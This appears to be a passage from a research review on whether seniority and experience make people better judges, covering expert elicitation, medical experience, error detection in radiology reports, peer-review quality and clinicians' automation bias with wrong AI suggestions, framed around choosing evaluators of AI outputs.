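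Before any discussion, performance didn't clearly differ by age, academic title, type of employer or previous work as an expert adviser on the reef, and years of experience made no important difference. Having published seemed to matter a little. The 54 participants with at least one paper or technical report gave ranges that contained the true value more often than the other 22 did, by a median of two questions in 13 (0.154). But people with many publications did no better than people with few, and Hemming and colleagues compared so many characteristics that one such difference could easily be due to chance.

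They also asked people to rate their own knowledge of five subjects, such as water quality and weather. The correlations between self-rating and error ran from −0.01 to −0.17. None was significant, but in all five subjects, people who rated themselves higher tended to make smaller errors. That is roughly what one would expect if the small benefit in the workshops were real.

The reef study provides less evidence about reputation. Participants nominated people they considered experts, and people who had some insight but whom others would not call experts. Only 13 of the first group and 6 of the second took part, which is too few to compare. Nobody had nominated the most accurate participants, but this was to be expected because 57 of the 76 participants had no nominations.

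A panel chosen by nomination would have leaned towards men, the more overconfident group. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts. After the researchers adjusted participants' ranges to a confidence level of 80%, men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%. The women's ranges were better calibrated but somewhat wider, and so less precise. Hemming and colleagues couldn't say whether the nominations were biased, because they didn't know how many men and women work in the field.

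For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected predictions over many years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Having a doctorate or more years in the field made almost no difference to their accuracy. The experts whom journalists called most often were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock's explanation is that people who see everything through one big idea make bold predictions, which suit television but are less accurate. The finding about experience shouldn't be applied to fields with better feedback, such as surgery. The finding about fame may apply more widely, because the media reward confidence in other fields too.

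Studies have also compared the judgements of psychotherapists and other mental health clinicians with known outcomes and diagnoses. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies with 4,607 clinicians. Clinicians with more experience, from training or practice, were more accurate, but by only 0.12 standard deviations. They describe this as a gain in accuracy of almost 13%, which makes it sound larger than it is. The difference is about what you would see if experienced clinicians were right 53% of the time and inexperienced ones 47%, and 53 is almost 13% more than 47. Studies from 1997 to 2010, with another 6,685 clinicians, found nearly the same difference, 0.16.

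Most of these studies compared people who all had some training. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal of it, and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, one of the largest in the collection. One study isn't enough to be sure, but perhaps most of the learning happens early. If so, a programme would gain a lot by replacing untrained evaluators with trained ones, but very little by swapping someone with five years of practice for someone with 25.

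Experience can even go with lower accuracy. Hertwig (2013) studied how emergency physicians, internists and family doctors diagnosed patients with nonspecific complaints (symptoms that don't point to any one disease). Their diagnoses were far better than chance, but the more experienced doctors tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). These cases are a hard test because vague complaints give doctors little to recognise.

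### Doctors' years in practice

The largest body of evidence on years of experience comes from medicine. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 59 articles, containing 62 evaluations, that related doctors' years in practice or age to what they knew or how well they treated patients.

| Result as years in practice increase | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 (52%) |
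| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 (21%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| No difference | 13 (21%) |
| Better on some or all outcomes | 2 (3%) |

All twelve studies of knowledge found that doctors with more years of experience knew less. In one, Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in the drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as the drug lidocaine given as a precaution. This held after the researchers allowed for differences between specialists and generalists.

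These studies tested doctors' knowledge of the current standard of care, and that knowledge goes out of date. They don't show that older doctors reason worse about unusual cases. They also don't show that doctors forget what they learned, because the studies compared doctors of different ages at one time, and the older ones had trained under different recommendations. The cause hardly matters for checking AI outputs, because a doctor who still relies on the old treatment might approve an AI answer that recommends it and flag one that recommends the new treatment.

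Patients' survival is a tougher measure than a quiz, but only seven of the studies looked at health outcomes. Choudhry and colleagues consider the study by Norcini and colleagues the strongest. It covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors, and adjusted for how ill the patients were and how many such patients each doctor saw. Mortality was 0.5% higher for every year since the doctor had graduated, but the standard error was 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 1%.

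Some studies found exceptions in the other direction too. In one, doctors with 6 to 15 years in practice did better than both newer and older colleagues. In another, older doctors were more likely than younger ones to order a recommended urine test for patients with diabetes.

*Does Practice Make Perfect*, an April 2005 commentary for clinicians, considered possible objections to the review: the search could have missed studies with the opposite result, the findings could be due to chance because few of the studies had set out to examine experience, and experience might bring benefits that nobody measured. It rejected all of these, mainly because the results were so consistent and the measures so varied.

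The objection that the review missed relevant studies deserves more weight. Choudhry and colleagues searched for phrases such as "physician age", and they acknowledge that no search term reliably finds studies with data on experience. Researchers are more likely to mention a doctor's age in an abstract if it turned out to matter, so this search would tend to miss studies that found no difference. Consistent results among the studies it found don't rule out that bias. The review also counted results without pooling their sizes, because the studies used too many different measures. Its 52% therefore describes how often a decline appeared, not how large it was.

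Newer studies are less discouraging. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), a review of 52 studies published between June 2004 and November 2020, found no clear link between experience and overall quality of care. But more experienced doctors did better on safety, particularly in surgery. That fits the theory, since surgeons get both practice and quick feedback. Doctors have to read to know which drug is currently recommended, however, and one who stops reading may get no sign that anything is wrong.

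### Finding planted errors

Estimating a number or treating a patient differs from checking finished work. Experiments with planted errors are more similar to it, but two of them produced conflicting results.

In the experiment with diagrams of simple business processes, Boutin and colleagues also scored each kind of diagram separately. The analysts scored about 4 percentage points higher than the novices on diagrams with errors of meaning and about 7 points higher on diagrams with wrong symbols or connections, but 9 points lower on diagrams without errors. The two groups may have made different mistakes, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

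If the differences are real, they seem to reflect a lower threshold for flagging errors. The extra catches and extra false alarms balanced out in the experiment because two thirds of the diagrams had errors, but they wouldn't in a programme where 5% of outputs are flawed. Among 1,000 outputs in such a programme, a group that differed from the novices in this way would catch about three more flaws and raise about 86 more false alarms.

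When analysts misjudged a diagram that contained an invalid symbol, they were significantly more likely than novices to have reported a different, non-existent fault rather than no fault. Boutin and colleagues suggest that people who work with messy real diagrams expect defects and overthink simple diagrams. Performance also fell as the number of past projects rose, with a correlation of −0.40. This was the only one of six measures of past experience to reach significance, although more experience went with worse performance on the other five too.

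Radiology gives the clearest case of senior people doing better. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether an AI model could proofread radiologists' written reports on scans. For comparison, they gave the same task to 12 radiologists: four seniors, four attendings (qualified specialists below the seniors) and four residents (still in specialist training). Everyone read 100 Chinese emergency reports without the scans. Half of the reports were sound, and the other half contained 64 planted errors, such as "right" for "left", a missing finding or millimetres for centimetres.

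| | Seniors | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by each reader | 72%, 73%, 84%, 94% | 66%, 69%, 69%, 70% | 36%, 41%, 52%, 53% |
| Average | 81% | 68% | 45% |
| False alarms per 100 reports, average | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Discrimination (d′), approximate | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The averages and d′ values are new calculations from the published counts. The d′ values are rough because the study counted catches per error but false alarms per report. Even so, seniors caught far more errors than residents while raising about as many false alarms, so they were better at telling sound text from flawed text, not just more willing to flag errors.

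The sample was small, with four readers of each rank, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences between ranks. The readers worked in two groups of six, with two people of each rank in each group. In both groups, the two seniors came first, the two attendings next and the two residents last. If rank made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 90 for one group and 1 in 8,100 for both. These particular residents may still not be typical of residents elsewhere. In a second test with 60 errors from reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals, one resident caught 62% and one attending caught 72%.

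The result also goes against the prediction that juniors would do better on flaws that are easy to recognise but tedious to find. Shen and colleagues had a category for slips in dates, units, image numbers and punctuation, which require little or no medical knowledge to spot. Seniors caught 77% of these and residents 23%. Seniors also caught more confusions of left and right, 88% compared with 57%.

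That gap might come from practice at checking reports, since medical knowledge can hardly explain it. Senior doctors at this hospital review reports that others have written, so they had probably spent years doing almost exactly what the experiment asked of them. The residents were more used to writing reports and having a senior correct them. If this is the explanation, seniority helped because it came with a checking job, and a senior radiologist who does only research might do no better than a resident.

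Some of the residents' weakness may also be easy to fix. One group of six readers worked under conditions meant to match those in which the AI model had first studied six example reports. The two residents in that group caught 29 of 36 left-right confusions, while the two in the other group caught 12 of 36 (each resident had 18 to find). The groups contained different people, so the examples may not explain the difference. But a programme could easily find out by showing its junior evaluators a few typical errors before they start and scoring them on a short test.

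Rank stood out clearly here, while status hardly mattered in the workshops, partly because testing a reader on 64 errors gives a fairly precise score and six questions are too few for that. The tasks also differed. The senior radiologists were doing something they had practised, on material whose mistakes were familiar to them. The workshop participants had to put numbers on facts that few of them could have encountered in that form, and decades in a field give little practice at that. When considering a senior candidate for AI evaluation, it is therefore useful to ask how often they have done this kind of checking and found out whether they were right.

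The radiologists had an easier job than most people who check AI outputs, because they knew they were looking for errors and half of the reports contained at least one. When Shen and colleagues ran the AI model on 800 ordinary reports, it found 117 genuine errors, or about one for every seven reports. Staying attentive is harder when errors are that rare, and a busy senior reviewer may skim. Everyone in the experiment had a reason to look closely, so it mainly measured whether they could recognise an error when they saw one.

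The radiologists were also reading text by other radiologists, and the planted errors copied the slips people make when they type or dictate. A language model seldom writes "right" for "left" by accident, but it may fluently describe a finding that isn't there. In these studies, nobody had to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. A senior radiologist who is excellent at catching a colleague's typing errors may still trust a confidently worded AI report too much, or be too quick to dismiss a correct one.

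## Records of peer review

A journal or conference that receives a paper asks a few researchers to look for flaws in it and recommend whether to publish it. These reviewers range from doctoral students to heads of department. Editors at some journals then rate each review to know whom to ask again. Peer review is the closest long-running human practice to checking AI outputs, because reviewers read technical arguments by people who want to persuade them and have no answer key. Reviewers also work unpaid, alongside their other duties. Their records therefore show what people of different seniority do when they can choose how closely to look, unlike the proofreading experiment, in which the radiologists all had a reason to look closely.

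One difference is time. A reviewer usually has weeks for one paper, while an evaluator may have minutes for an AI output.

### Rank, training and editors' ratings

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its specialty, have long scored every review from 1 to 5, where 3 means satisfactory. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) used these scores to find out which reviewers did best. It covered 2,856 reviews from 2002 to 2005, written by 306 reviewers and rated by 32 editors. In a survey about their careers, the reviewers reported finishing their specialist training an average of 15.7 years earlier, and 61% were associate or full professors.

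Callaham and Tercier compared acceptable reviews (rated 3 or more) with unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) with satisfactory ones. Academic rank did not predict a review's quality in either comparison, and neither did training in critical appraisal or having led a funded research project. Reviewers from university-run hospitals did somewhat better in both comparisons. Members of an editorial board wrote more of the excellent reviews, but journals may appoint people to boards because they review well.

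The paper is inconsistent about years of experience. In the abstract, Callaham and Tercier report that reviewers under ten years past their training wrote better reviews in the multivariable analysis, which allows for all the reviewers' other characteristics. In the results, this advantage appears only when they consider experience on its own. It is not among the significant predictors they list for the multivariable analysis, on which they said they would base their main conclusions. So the study doesn't establish that less experienced reviewers are better.

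Less experienced reviewers had only a small advantage, even before adjustment. Their odds of writing an acceptable review were 1.66 times those of more experienced reviewers. If 93% of the more experienced reviewers' reviews were acceptable, about 96% of the less experienced reviewers' would be.

Callaham and Tercier measured how well all the survey answers together predicted review quality by calculating the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen better review above a randomly chosen worse one. Guessing gives 0.50, and their models reached 0.52 and 0.53. These values look low given the paper's other results, because the unadjusted odds ratio for working at a university hospital (2.14) implies about 0.59 by itself. But even 0.59 wouldn't help much in choosing reviewers.

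The prediction was weak partly because the journal had already removed the worst reviewers. It stops using people who regularly score 1 or 2, and only 7% of the reviews in the study scored that low. Rank might predict more among unscreened applicants, although the study gives no evidence that it would.

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question, by Stossel (1985), Evans (1993), Black (1998) and Kliewer (2005). The table is based on their summary.

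| Study | Reviewers | Went with better ratings | No clear link with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stossel | *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | Not combining high rank with a reputation as a leader | |
| Evans | 201 specialists in internal medicine | Age under 40, a top US institution | Rank, leadership posts, many publications |
| Black | *BMJ* | Age under 40, training in epidemiology or statistics | Academic post, publications, editorial board |
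| Kliewer | A radiology journal | Younger age, an academic workplace | Rank, years of reviewing |

None of these studies found that higher-ranking reviewers wrote better reviews. Stossel's high-status reviewers did worst and refused most often, but Stossel didn't specify how the editors judged their reputations. Younger reviewers did better in three of the studies, but age isn't the same as experience. Kliewer found that review quality was linked to age but not to years of reviewing.

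The effect of age may also be tiny. In Black's study, being under 40 and having statistical training together explained only 2% of the variation in review quality, a correlation of 0.14. Evans reported a much larger contrast, with a 7% chance of a good review from one kind of reviewer and an 87% chance from another. The reviewers in the 87% group were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and didn't know who had written the paper, and only 4% of reviewers met all four conditions.

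### Fourteen years of falling scores

Comparing younger reviewers with older ones doesn't show whether individuals change, so Michael Callaham, the editor-in-chief of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and Charles McCulloch followed about 1,500 of the journal's reviewers from 1994 to 2008. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) reports that the reviewers' scores fell by an average of 0.04 points a year. *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (Retraction Watch, 2010) quotes the study's finding that 92% of reviewers got worse and 8% improved slightly.

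The decline is slow. Earlier work had put the smallest difference that matters to an editor at half a point, which the average reviewer would take 12.5 years to lose. But reviewers' average scores in the 2007 study had a standard deviation of 0.7, so a loss of 0.4 points over a decade is more than half a standard deviation.

The journal's overall average did not fall, because new recruits scored higher than the people they replaced. This turnover may also explain why the 2007 study found so little effect of experience. If a journal drops reviewers as their scores fall, the experienced reviewers who remain are those whose scores fell least. Callaham wrote in a reply to a reader, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007), that good reviewers usually stay good for many years, but that the journal had to retire some whose scores kept falling.

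Callaham and McCulloch suggested that reviewers might think more slowly with age, have outdated knowledge, or lose motivation as other work competes for their time. Mayden (2012), in *Peer Review*, also lists rising expectations as a proposed cause. If editors expect more from a review each year, scores can fall without the reviews getting worse.

Callaham himself favoured motivation as the explanation. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, he said that he was no longer willing to set out all his concerns in as much detail as he once did, and that many manuscripts now fell into predictable categories. Of the three stages of catching an error, lower motivation would make reviewers look less closely and report less, but would not make them worse at recognising errors.

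Senior reviewers may not have written some of the reviews attributed to them. Several scientists commenting on the same article said that busy professors pass reviews to their students and postdocs, sometimes without checking them afterward. Callaham agreed that this happens, though his reviewers were supposed to ask permission and rarely did. Nobody knows how common it is, but it would make the difference between junior and senior reviewers look smaller than it is.

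### What the ratings measure

All of these findings depend on editors' opinions of the reviews. An editor may value a review for being thorough, polite or helpful to the authors, even if it misses the paper's worst mistake. A reader of Davis gave the example of a brilliant senior researcher who glances at a paper and correctly says that it should be rejected, but who would get a poor rating for not explaining how to improve it.

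Length alone can raise a review's rating. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded version, and the padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, the effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.39 points. Separately, when two people rated the same reviews, they disagreed on how to rank them about 30% of the time.

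In *Measuring the developmental function of peer review*, Garcia-Costa, Squazzoni and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.3 million reports for 740 journals. They used a computer to score how fully each report covered subjects such as methods, statistics and limitations, based on 1,565 related terms. Junior reviewers' reports scored about 8% higher than senior reviewers'. Counting words this way removes the editor's opinion, but a report can mention statistics many times and still miss an error in the main calculation. Garcia-Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that senior reviewers may simply write more concisely.

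Ratings do contain some information about how well reviewers find flaws. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers sent reviewers an invented manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviewers who reported more of the flaws tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was only moderate. The records are therefore reasonable evidence about diligence and weaker evidence about the ability to find errors. How much this matters for AI oversight depends on whether the developer needs written critiques or only a decision to release or reject an output. The terse professor may serve well in the second case, but the first requires evaluators who explain their judgments.

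### Students chosen by a trial review

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) of whether very junior people could review as well as the conference's usual reviewers. The recruits were mainly master's students, early doctoral students and recent graduates from five leading US universities.

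The organisers first ran a pretest. Each of 187 student volunteers received one of 19 papers that had no public reviews, and 134 returned a review. For most papers, the authors judged the reviews they received. Members of the team also read the reviews, with an outside expert covering two papers. The judges did not see the students' experience or the numerical scores the students had given the papers. The organisers invited the 52 students whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, and all accepted.

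The students then reviewed real ICML submissions, usually three each. They could ask a senior researcher questions, and they received examples and extra reminders. Many first drafts discussed the authors instead of the paper, so the organisers asked the students to fix this. In total, the mentoring took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job.

Meta-reviewers rated the reviews from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded them), without being told which reviewers were in the experiment. The main pool consisted of "curated" reviewers, whom the conference organisers had invited, and "self-nominated" ones, who were mostly earlier in their careers.

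| | Reviewers | Rated reviews | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students chosen by pretest | 52 | 111 | 2.26 | 4,759 |
| Main pool | 3,012 | 11,624 | 2.08 | 2,858 |
| Curated reviewers | 2,060 | 8,035 | 2.11 | 2,953 |
| Self-nominated reviewers | 952 | 3,589 | 2.02 | 2,647 |

The students' lead of 0.18 is equivalent to raising 18 in every 100 reviews by one grade, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students also took part in more of the discussions and updated their reviews more often after the authors replied.

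This shows that a pretest followed by guidance can find good reviewers whom the usual criteria exclude. Only 12% of the 52 chosen met the publication and reviewing requirements for nominating themselves. Their CVs would hardly have distinguished them from the other volunteers either. Of those chosen, 37% had reviewed before and 77% had publications, compared with 36% and 72% of everyone who completed the pretest.

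The experiment compared the best 39% of the students who finished the pretest with nearly everyone in the main pool, so it does not show that juniors in general review better than seniors. Within the main pool, the more senior curated group got better ratings than the self-nominated group. This isn't a clean test of seniority either, because some curated reviewers were invited for having reviewed well the year before.

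A rough calculation shows how much selection alone could explain. Picking the best 52 of 134 students gives a group about one standard deviation above average on the pretest. The confidence interval for the students' later ratings implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. If all 134 students would have averaged 2.08 at ICML, the same as the main pool, a correlation of about 0.36 between the pretest and later ratings would be enough to put the chosen 52 at 2.26. That would be a fairly strong correlation between reviews of different papers, so selection may well not be the whole explanation.

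The students' working conditions also helped. They had three papers each, against an average of 5.4 in the main pool, and the papers matched their expertise better. Their reviews were two thirds longer, and meta-reviewers may have rewarded the length itself. The padding effect from the NeurIPS experiment, scaled to this difference in length and to a three-point scale, would account for 0.06 to 0.09 points, or a third to a half of the students' lead. This estimate is crude, and the extra text at ICML, unlike the padding, presumably had some content.

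The students may also have done better because reviewing was new to them, as people may put more effort into their first reviews than into later ones. Stelmakh and colleagues point to data from NeurIPS 2020, where first-time reviewers got higher ratings than those who had reviewed for a major conference before. The difference at NeurIPS was smaller than the one at ICML, so novelty is probably only part of the explanation. If it did contribute, some of the students' lead would disappear after a few conferences.

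The mentoring probably mattered less than the pretest. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* reports a randomised trial in which a medical journal paired new reviewers with experienced ones. The 24 who completed the mentoring wrote reviews of about the same quality as the 22 in the control group. The mentoring differed from ICML's, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But Retraction Watch also cites studies in which written feedback and short training courses did little for reviewers, so a programme with a limited budget should probably spend it on finding good evaluators first.

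Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could check technical details such as proofs, while senior reviewers judge a paper's wider importance. Their experiment did not test this division of labour. They don't recommend replacing experienced reviewers.

### Reviewers close to the topic

For checking a paper on thyroid disease, knowledge of thyroid disease matters more than seniority. Studies of grant review have examined reviewers' closeness to the topic separately from their rank. They measure closeness from publications, so it is only a proxy for domain knowledge.

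Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a competition at a US medical school for research proposals on hormone-related diseases (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They recruited 142 junior and senior researchers from inside and outside the field as evaluators, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them. To measure how close each proposal was to an evaluator's own work, the team compared its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

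Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant pairings. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's problems. That is plausible, but nobody could observe the proposals' true quality, so the specialists may just have been too harsh. The experiment shows that they find fault more readily, but it can't directly show that they are better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The same difficulty arises when experts judge research proposals written by AI.

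The effect of closeness did not differ significantly between junior and senior evaluators, but this comparison is very imprecise. The data are compatible both with no effect among seniors and with an effect 50% stronger than among juniors.

Highly novel proposals, which combined keywords in ways that earlier research had not, also received lower scores. This could reflect entrenchment, but it could also be that novel proposals are worse on average, since the experimenters couldn't assign novelty at random. They also did not report whether senior evaluators penalised novelty more than junior ones did, so the result isn't evidence against seniors.

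Testing whether specialists judge better requires a later measure of quality. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) uses citations as that measure for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li matched almost 100,000 applications to publications by the same applicants and counted the publications' citations. This worked even for rejected applications, because many applicants had nearly finished the research before they applied and published it anyway.

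Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants get more citations, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would confuse the effect of closeness with that of quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar scientific qualifications but less influence. To avoid the confusion, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent ones.

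Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the application's quality. So reviewers favoured their own area, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in it. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Citations are a far from perfect measure of quality because they also reflect how fashionable a subject is, but they don't depend on the reviewers' or editors' opinions of the reviews.

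Reviewers whose own work was close to the application's topic were more lenient at the NIH and harsher in the medical school's competition. This could be because NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it in committee, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals. Specialists may want a colleague to succeed when they know who the applicant is, but may concentrate on a proposal's flaws when they see only the text.

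Li's results are a reason to choose evaluators of AI outputs who know the exact subject, even if they have a stake in it. A programme can hide which company's model wrote an output, much as the medical school hid applicants' names. That should reduce favouritism, but it won't make specialists and generalists equally strict. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores for each evaluator's usual severity and distance from the topic. Without this correction, an output could fail just because a specialist evaluated it.

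## Experiments in which clinicians see wrong AI classifications

Peer reviewers and the radiologists in the proofreading experiment judged other people's work, but medical researchers have also tested clinicians who see an AI system's answer while making a diagnosis. The answer is a label, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", or a mark around a suspicious spot on an image. Some answers are wrong, and the researchers compare how well clinicians of different experience levels do when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

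The gap between clinicians' accuracy with correct AI suggestions and their accuracy with wrong ones can overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone, 80% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one (invented figures). The gap is 60 points, but wrong suggestions lower accuracy by only 40, and correct ones raise it by the other 20. To measure the harm, researchers also need the same clinicians' accuracy without AI.

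### Mammograms with wrong labels

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

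| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated five or six correctly on average, while inexperienced ones rated only two or three correctly. Moderately experienced radiologists did hardly any better than inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

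The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not compare these results with reading without AI. The gaps therefore combine harm from wrong suggestions with help from right ones. The very experienced group may also have done better on the 12 mammograms because they were better at reading mammograms, not because they relied less on the AI.

The very experienced group's overall lead over the inexperienced depends on how often the AI is wrong. Calculated from the figures in the table, the lead is 9.5 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, and just under 4 points if 5% are wrong. This calculation assumes that people would react to errors the same way if errors were rarer, but they might trust a more reliable system more.

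### False marks and missing marks

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine readers to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. The readers were three residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks of a commercial AI system and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one spot that was not an aneurysm.

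The table shows each group's results without AI and then with it. The first two results columns cover the ten false marks. Three readers in each group judged these marks, giving 30 ratings per group. Sensitivity here refers to finding real aneurysms, and specificity to correctly clearing patients.

| Readers | Falsely marked spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm | Follow-up MRI scans recommended | Sensitivity | Specificity |
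|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally sure that these spots were harmless. The false marks then changed the residents' minds far more than anyone else's, so this experiment is better evidence than the mammography one that experience protects against a wrong AI. But the residents also gained the most from the AI. They missed almost a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it.

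The senior readers may have done well partly because two senior neuroradiologists decided which marks were false. A more definitive test was available for only one patient, so any mistake common among neuroradiologists would count as correct.

The scans also contained no aneurysm that the AI had missed, so the experiment tested only false alarms. Cases that an AI misses can mislead even very experienced people. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, studied ten mammogram readers from the English breast screening programme, half of whom had 14 or more years of experience. They read mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that made its own errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. However,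 specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases the AI had wrongly marked.

The readers handled false alarms better than misses, perhaps because they could inspect and reject a wrong mark but had no mark to show them where to look when the AI missed something. The AI also attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them. But everyone read without AI first and with it second, so some of the changes could have another cause. The experiment also had no junior group, so it can't show whether less experienced readers would have done worse.

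Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with AI. These differences seem too small to explain why readers lost almost half their sensitivity. Some readers may have seen the cancer but decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, in which case telling them to look more carefully wouldn't help much.

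### Abandoning a correct diagnosis

Overseers can abandon a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion, or reject a suggestion that would have corrected them. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) measured both mistakes. The researchers showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order with AI suggestions. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 3 of the 21 were wrong.

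Hedman and colleagues measure automation bias as a ratio, using the cases in which a person was right without the AI and the AI was wrong. People switched to a wrong diagnosis in 174 of these cases and kept the right one in 148, which gives 174 ÷ 148 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 therefore does not indicate independence, because it means that people gave up half of their correct diagnoses. The ratio for rejecting good advice uses the cases in which the person was wrong without the AI and the AI was right. People kept a wrong diagnosis in 746 of these cases and switched to the right one in 784, which gives about 0.95.

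The last two columns of the table show each published ratio r as a percentage, r ÷ (1 + r), which is easier to understand.

| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy alone on the 3 images | Accuracy with wrong AI | Gave up a correct diagnosis | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 58% | 52% |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 40% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 52% | 43% |
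| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 47% | 40% |

The most experienced doctors did best on both measures. They rejected good advice less often than anyone else, the opposite of what we would expect if seniority made people stubborn. But Hedman and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". These doctors gave up almost half of their correct diagnoses, and their accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, because they had more correct diagnoses to lose.

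Not every change of mind was due to the AI. When a person and the AI had both been right, the person still switched to a wrong diagnosis 9% of the time, presumably because many first answers were guesses. When the person had been right and the AI was wrong, the rate was 54% overall. Comparing these rates somewhat exaggerates the AI's effect, since people were less accurate on the three photographs with wrong suggestions even before they saw the suggestions. The pattern might also have been different with other images, since only three had wrong suggestions.

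Experienced doctors didn't have the same advantage in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 4 experts and 18 non-experts judged 96 videos with and without a real AI system. By the published counts, when the AI was wrong, experts gave up 5 of 18 correct diagnoses (28%) and non-experts gave up 15 of 52 (29%). When the AI was right and their own diagnosis was wrong, experts stayed wrong in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%).

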